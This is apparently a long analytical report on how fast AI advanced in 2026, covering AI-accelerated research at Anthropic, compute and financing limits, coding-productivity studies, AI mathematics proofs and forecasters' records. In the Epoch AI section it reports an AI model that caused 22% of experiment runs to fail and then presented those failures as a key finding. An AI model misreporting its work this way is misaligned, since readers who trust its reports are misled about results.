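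In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents a more open problem, asking whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

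Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing than at carrying it out. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but falls well short when it has to choose the goal. People are still better at picking problems worth solving, spotting results that look unreliable and knowing when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic has a more encouraging result on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These figures suggest that newer models are getting better at choosing the next step, which is easier than choosing between whole projects.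 They don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

Anthropic argues that progress comes mostly from many small steps, so AI could speed it up a lot without good judgment about which research to pursue. This is plausible for the current speed-up. But if people still have to choose the projects, their time will eventually limit how fast progress can go.

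### Is AI already speeding up Anthropic?

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic started from research results rather than from the researchers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

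On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz, a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the public models' scores, but not those of Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain.

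The forecasting group AI Futures Project combined the two figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is roughly this:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

In the model used for the table above, a speed-up of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of almost 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is different from making employees 1.7 times as productive. The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

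The estimate assumes that a point on Anthropic's index means the same amount of progress before and after October 2025, that the earlier pace would have continued without AI, and that METR's guess of 80% is about right. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

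| Overall speed-up | AI's share of it | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

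Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated that one of its main indicators implied 1.97. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold.

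The public evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, and a factor between 1.2 and 1.7 seems reasonable. The evidence that Anthropic redacted may give METR good grounds for the higher end.

None of this yet shows a self-sustaining loop, because METR's figure describes the average pace over a year. Finding out whether the uplift is rising requires at least two measurements made in the same way. Lifland and colleagues tried assuming that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. That would be a steep rise, but the May figure has much weaker support than the November one.

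### Experiments need computing power

The number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the number of chips they use to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips multiplies research effort by only 1.41. The loop then needs r above 2 instead of 1. Of the three values worked out earlier (0.4, 1 and 2.1), only 2.1 exceeds this threshold, and only slightly.

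This objection is strong, but it treats computing power as more fixed than it is. Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and if that held for every experiment, the threshold would fall back to 1. Such savings are harder to get for experiments that have to match the size of the newest models. Companies are also buying more chips, which speeds up research even if the loop can't sustain itself. And a researcher with better judgement wastes fewer experiments, though models still lag behind people in judgement.

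METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A related objection is that large software gains may appear only in larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM suggests this, because it grows with model size. AI researchers limited to small experiments would then miss some of the best ideas, or find improvements that don't work at full size, as happened with the April result on supervision. Some improvements do carry over to larger models, including the changes an agent found for *nanochat*. As long as companies keep enlarging their training runs, this limit is more likely to slow the loop than stop it.

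### Research cannot be split without limit

Standard growth models assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

Many AI experiments consist of steps that must be done in order. More chips let a company run more of these experiments at once, but don't make any of them finish sooner. Suppose a project takes 20 days of thinking and coding and 20 days of training runs. AI that does the thinking and coding ten times faster cuts the project from 40 days to 22, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

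AI researchers working in large numbers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is difficult if they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The limit isn't permanent, because research can improve the tools for dividing work. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let one project use more computing at once. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes after AI has taken over research, assuming that r is high enough for the loop to take off in the standard model:

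- If the tools for dividing work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result holds and growth keeps speeding up.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, growth still keeps speeding up, but less quickly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

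AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, after which coordination could again become a limit as the number of copies grows. Each copy may also become a better researcher much faster than a person can, which wouldn't require dividing the work further.

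Nobody has measured how quickly the number of AI agents that can usefully work together is rising. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small GPT-2 faster. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

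## Checking the trend against real work

If AI's gains on tests are real, they should also appear in ordinary work. They should be measured in finished output, because a programmer can write ten times as much code without any customer getting a better product. A good check counts something people outside the project want, such as released programs or freelance work that a client accepts. It compares people with and without AI, or the same people before and after they start using it, and runs long enough for them to learn the tools.

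### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

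Output per developer took until the tenth month to nearly double. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with practice to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so a one-month trial would have missed most of the gain. They couldn't tie the rest of the near doubling, a factor of about 1.33, to AI.

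Pull requests got larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, but with twice as many changes, that still means twice as many reverts.

The flat share is also less reassuring than it seems, because fewer people were looking for mistakes. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviewers covered more changes than people did.

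The company was close to ideal for AI and paid for the tools without limits, so the researchers treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain barely appeared in the oldest code. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### From lines of code to users

Merging a pull request is only one step toward releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also tracked later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers with no recorded use of an AI tool were probably using AI privately.

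The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| What the developer produces | Output after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
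| Releases | 1.3-fold |

The gain is 17-fold in lines of code but only 30% in releases. Measured in doublings, the gain in releases is less than a tenth of the gain in lines. The 30% may be a little too low as a measure of output, since it counts a major new version and a small fix equally, and each release may now contain more.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store but little on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write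 for themselves, where some of the benefit could be.

An estimate based on somewhat older tools is consistent with this. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analyses over 30 million commits using a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US but had raised developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6%.

### Why the gain shrinks at each step

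Every release needs both code and human work, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to ship. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of that work. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas model, used earlier to estimate AI's effect on research. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is 0.25 for software, which means code is a very poor substitute for human work.

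If the two inputs have equal weights (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI contributes and H is what people contribute, both set to 1 at the start. The table keeps H at 1 and raises A.

| AI's contribution | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 1.26 |
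| 1,000-fold | 32 | 1.26 |

In the last column, output can't rise by more than 26%, however much code AI writes. If that output then passes through a second step of the same kind, the gain falls to 10%. Once AI has made code plentiful, almost all further progress comes from people's contribution. If that doubles while AI's is at 10-fold, output at the first step rises from 1.26 to 2.5.

Companies can also relieve the bottleneck by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on all code in early 2024, and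 46% as many on other code. Some of the decline may only reflect longer code, but it fits what happened at He's company. Lighter review immediately raises the number of finished changes, but any mistakes it lets through may take much longer to appear.

### Giving AI an employee's work

Software developers can at least use programs to test their code. Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of work, using tasks from its own staff. In November 2026, Hong reported that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

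Epoch AI had run a similar round in October with slightly older models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it used 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help, which is harsher than most workplaces, where a manager would send back a first draft with comments.

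The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed it in.

Work that earns a partial score can still be of little use. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the experiment may have been competent, but a reader who trusted the report would have been misled about those abilities.

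If Epoch AI drops each task that AI masters, "None met the standard" will stay true for longer than it should. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The tasks also come from a single small research group, so they are weak evidence of how well AI does other work, such as accountancy.

Paid freelance work gives a broader picture, with results over time. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI matched or beat the professional on about 16% of projects in July 2026, which is still low but a very fast rise from 2.5% when the index began. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What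 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that freelance projects come with clear instructions and little outside context, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the same months, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of work by one agent.

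On November 20, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. They relied heavily on AI. Alpöge's Riemann proof came out the same day.

No benchmark could have shown this. Benchmark writers normally need to know the answers, so a benchmark can't measure much beyond what people can already do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so that test too has little room left to show improvement. An unsolved problem has no answer that could have leaked into the training data. Mathematicians also chose these unsolved problems long before anyone thought of testing AI on them, so they weren't picked to suit the models.

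It is harder to tell how much came from people. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method for its September proof after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find the central idea by itself, but equally strong evidence that AI can turn such an idea into a complete proof.

We also can't tell from famous successes how often AI fails. OpenAI's release of October 6 is more useful for that. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians hadn't solved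 these problems, so 9% is a much better result than it would be on an exam.

Checking has become a bottleneck here as well. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the other 400 or so. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Linford (2026) describes such a case in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. By November 12, OpenAI hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof.

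### Why checkable work improves fastest

An automatic check supplies the reward for reinforcement learning and also lets a developer make many attempts at a task and keep the one that passes.

A model can look much more capable when software can check its answers. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and a proof checker will find the success. If the model designs informative experiments with the same success rate, a researcher would have to read all 5,000 designs to find the good ones, and a design picked at random has only a 0.1% chance of being good.

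Games show the effect clearly because the program determines who has won. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

How quickly AI will close the gap on open-ended work is unknown. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI is improving at this work. But the index started at 2.5%, so AI still fails at most projects.

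### Two opposite mistakes

A capability curve doesn't measure economic change, because it leaves out every step between a model's answer and a customer's use of it. A time horizon that doubles every four months doesn't mean that output doubles every four months, or even every four years. To forecast output in an industry, you need to know which steps AI can do, which ones still need people, and how fast companies are changing those. Some of that change is slow for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only where managers also reorganised the work. Software figures may not carry over to other industries either, since programmers took up AI earlier than most. Mollick (2026) also points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most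 jobs.

Slow economic change doesn't mean that AI can't do much. With an elasticity of 0.25, output rises by 26% whether AI contributes 10 times as much code or 1,000 times as much, so we can't use output to tell a good model from a far better one. We can use the mathematics results to do that, at least for work that a computer can check.

Slow change so far is also a poor guide to what comes next. When AI-made charts were nearly good enough, someone at Epoch AI still had to inspect and fix each one, so improving the charts saved little work. Once most first attempts were acceptable, Epoch AI partly automated the job.

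## Judging claims that the pace is alarming

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that the planning such systems needed wasn't happening. It called for developers and outside experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

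The letter contains no growth rate or forecast, so a chart of AI progress can't confirm or refute its claim as it stands. A claim like this is easier to judge when split into four parts.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Progress is fast | A growth rate and something to compare it with |
| Progress is getting faster | Rates for two periods on the same scale |
| Progress will continue | The limits on money, chips, power and building, and the record of people who forecast AI |
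| Progress outruns safeguards | How long protections take, compared with how quickly new capabilities arrive and spread |

Progress is fast by almost any comparison, and on technical work that a computer can check, it sped up in 2024, a year after the letter. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index hardly rose in the year after GPT-4, so no company released a clearly better model during the six months the pause would have covered. But the signatories were worried about what companies were training and how little anyone had prepared, and a flat year on the index doesn't show that either worry was unfounded.

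### Can the money last?

The cost of the largest training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, or about 43-fold over three years. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 in 2025 cost around $500 million. If that growth continued, the largest run would cost about $1.75 billion in 2026 and $75 billion in 2029.

The final run is only a small part of what a company spends on computing. The total computing bill has grown at a similar rate, 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, so the table also applies 3.5-fold growth to Anthropic's bill of about $40 billion a year. The table starts Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $65 billion, which the company reportedly reached by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). It assumes that revenue growth slows as it has at other technology companies, to 3-fold in the first year, 2-fold in the second and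 1.5-fold in the third.

| Year | Largest training run | Anthropic's computing bill | Anthropic's revenue, if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.75 billion | $40 billion | $65 billion |
| 2027 | $6 billion | $140 billion | $195 billion |
| 2028 | $21 billion | $490 billion | $390 billion |
| 2029 | $75 billion | $1,715 billion | $585 billion |

The company could still afford the largest run in 2029, at 13% of revenue, but not the rest of its computing. Its computing bill overtakes revenue in 2028 and is almost three times as large a year later.

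The result depends heavily on both growth rates. An older study, Epoch AI's *Rising costs training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $17 billion in 2029 instead of $75 billion. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $2.8 trillion in 2029 and easily cover the cost of that run.

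So far, revenue has grown faster than costs. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye offer two explanations. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, as ChatGPT did in 2022, in which case growth should soon slow. Or each new level of capability may open a new market, in which case rapid growth could continue as long as the models improve.

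Growth may have slowed during 2026. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again, and Nolan reported slower growth at Anthropic in the third quarter. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too rough for exact calculations. Anthropic also counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

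Revenue can't triple every year for long. At that rate, You and Bye calculate, the two companies would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth will slow before then or AI will have reshaped the economy.

A company can also spend money it hasn't earned yet. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease, and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

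Anthropic's suppliers made most of this possible. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google made a similar promise for the data centres. Most of the debt with Broadcom's backing pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. (The difference overstates what the promise is worth, because the unprotected lenders also get their money back last.)

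Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This seems right for 2027, when revenue in the table is still ahead of the computing bill. By 2029, though, the bill exceeds revenue by more than $1.1 trillion for one company in one year, over 20 times the debt Epoch AI found. Lenders are also relying on future revenue, so if revenue falls short, borrowing will get harder when the company needs it most.

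### Chips, electricity and building time

More spending adds computing power only if there are chips to buy. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still wouldn't meet demand. Some of that money pays for electricity contracts and future sites instead of chips. In 2025 the shortage was in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers could make enough of the processors themselves.

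Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. If the leading developers together used 40% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grew 4-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over two years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production, which would cut its growth from two doublings a year to about 1.3.

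Epoch AI expects a limit of this kind within a few years. Raising it would require faster chip production and construction across the industry, which is already investing close to $1 trillion a year. The final training run could keep growing 5-fold a year for longer, because it uses only a small part of a developer's computing. This may be why Epoch AI describes the main trends on its dashboard as set to continue through 2030.

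Electricity is harder to scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each expected to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, at least 2.5 times as much as a year earlier. If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year for three more years, each would have between 78 and 94 gigawatts. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million US homes, so each company would use as much electricity as 80 to 90 million homes. Broadcom and its financial partners have announced plans to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. At that growth rate, the two companies together would need 60 to 75 gigawatts by then, so they would have to find most of it elsewhere.

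A data centre needs a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment, and companies that already control such sites have something scarce to sell. Anthropic's five sites belong to several developers, so construction can go ahead at all of them at once.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a project that starts in December 2026 will open around the beginning of 2029. Most of the large sites that will open by 2028 must therefore already be under way, which makes the next two years easier to forecast than the years after. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at today's largest site. That implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Training compute is growing much faster, but developers can also increase it by training for longer or linking several sites.

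The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, notes that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in the US. Local opposition could slow construction, but it would lower the growth rate for good only if it stopped projects altogether or made each new group of projects wait longer than the last. If it added one year to every project and computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry would have only 40% as much new computing as planned at any given date, but growth would return to its old rate after the first year.

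Given these limits, computing is likely to keep growing quickly through 2027 and probably 2028. Growth at the present rate through 2029 would require revenue, electricity and chip production all to rise extraordinarily fast. A slower rate, such as 2.5-fold a year, could still be alarming, since it is far above the original Moore's law. If AI research speeds itself up enough, better software could make up for some of the shortfall in chips.

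### How *AI 2027* has scored

The alternative to adding up limits is to ask people who forecast AI and check how accurate they have been. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is unusually easy to check because it describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and then surpass people at everything, and it gives numbers to compare with what happens.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so changes that take 12 months in the scenario were taking about 18. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

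The average hides large differences between subjects:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although the largest training run probably did not.
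- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario had started from too high a figure.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and their choices affected the score. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, so they averaged by subject instead, which lowered their score to between 58% and 66%. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo's model produced, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

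The scenario also has numbers for the end of 2026, which Lifland and Kokotajlo listed in advance as things to watch. It put the leading company's revenue at $55 billion a year, which Anthropic passed by July. It also had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. The group reckoned that reality was about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure if AI had really sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold by November. But models were far behind the scenario on the length of tasks they could complete. Its pace implied that they would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three working weeks, while METR's November figure was about one week, and only at a 50% chance.

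### Dates that moved both ways

The same forecasters have published median dates for AI that matches or beats the leading human experts on nearly every kind of mental work. A median date is one by which the forecaster thinks such AI has an even chance of arriving. The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The third applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

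| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated how far the forecasters pushed back their dates in 2025. They compared the new medians with 2027, the year the forecasters had previously thought most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Someone who reports the most likely year one year and the median the next will find a delay of almost three years, even if the forecast hasn't changed.

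In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier for several reasons. In METR's data, the time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. This part of the change came from his judgement about what automation requires, not from a measurement of speed.

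*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier in August. On November 10, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected 2027 to bring AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

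They reached the new dates by several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from AI, gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. But these methods rely largely on evidence from one company, and outsiders can't inspect much of that evidence, so the agreement between the methods supports the dates less than it seems to.

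Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, then moved back by about as much, or more, in the next ten. That is too much movement to treat the date as known to within a year. The November forecast is a good reason to prepare for 2027 without counting on it.

### A panel with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. In its survey from April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

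These dates are for a different milestone. The AI has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every occupation that isn't mainly physical, it has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Most of the panel also has to agree that such an AI exists. This milestone requires less skill than beating the top experts, but its requirements for cost and breadth are stricter.

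The dates are also conditional. The panel first gave the chance of reaching the milestone before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then gave a date assuming that it happens. An 80% chance of an even chance by 2050 is about 40%. To find the year with an overall chance of 50%, we need the year by which the conditional chance is 62.5%. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year falls in the late 2050s. (Combining medians from different people in this way is only approximate.)

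The panel has underestimated short-term progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Experts expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The median expert expected 8-hour tasks by 2030. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will go from 3.1 hours to 8 in less than six months.

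An earlier panel's forecasts were less accurate. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

Forecasters haven't underestimated everything, though. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 81%. But they guessed only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That 48% success rate means little by itself, because it depends on how bold the predictions were.

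The panels' errors on mathematics and time horizons are a good reason to distrust their slow forecasts for work that software can check. They are a much weaker reason to doubt the 2050 date, which depends on every kind of office job, including the open-ended work where AI is weakest. The serious forecasts range from 2027 to the 2050s, partly because they cover different things.

### Are safeguards falling behind?

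Capability could grow very fast without outrunning protection, if protection grew just as fast. To find out, researchers could record three dates for each dangerous capability, such as finding a certain kind of security flaw without human help:

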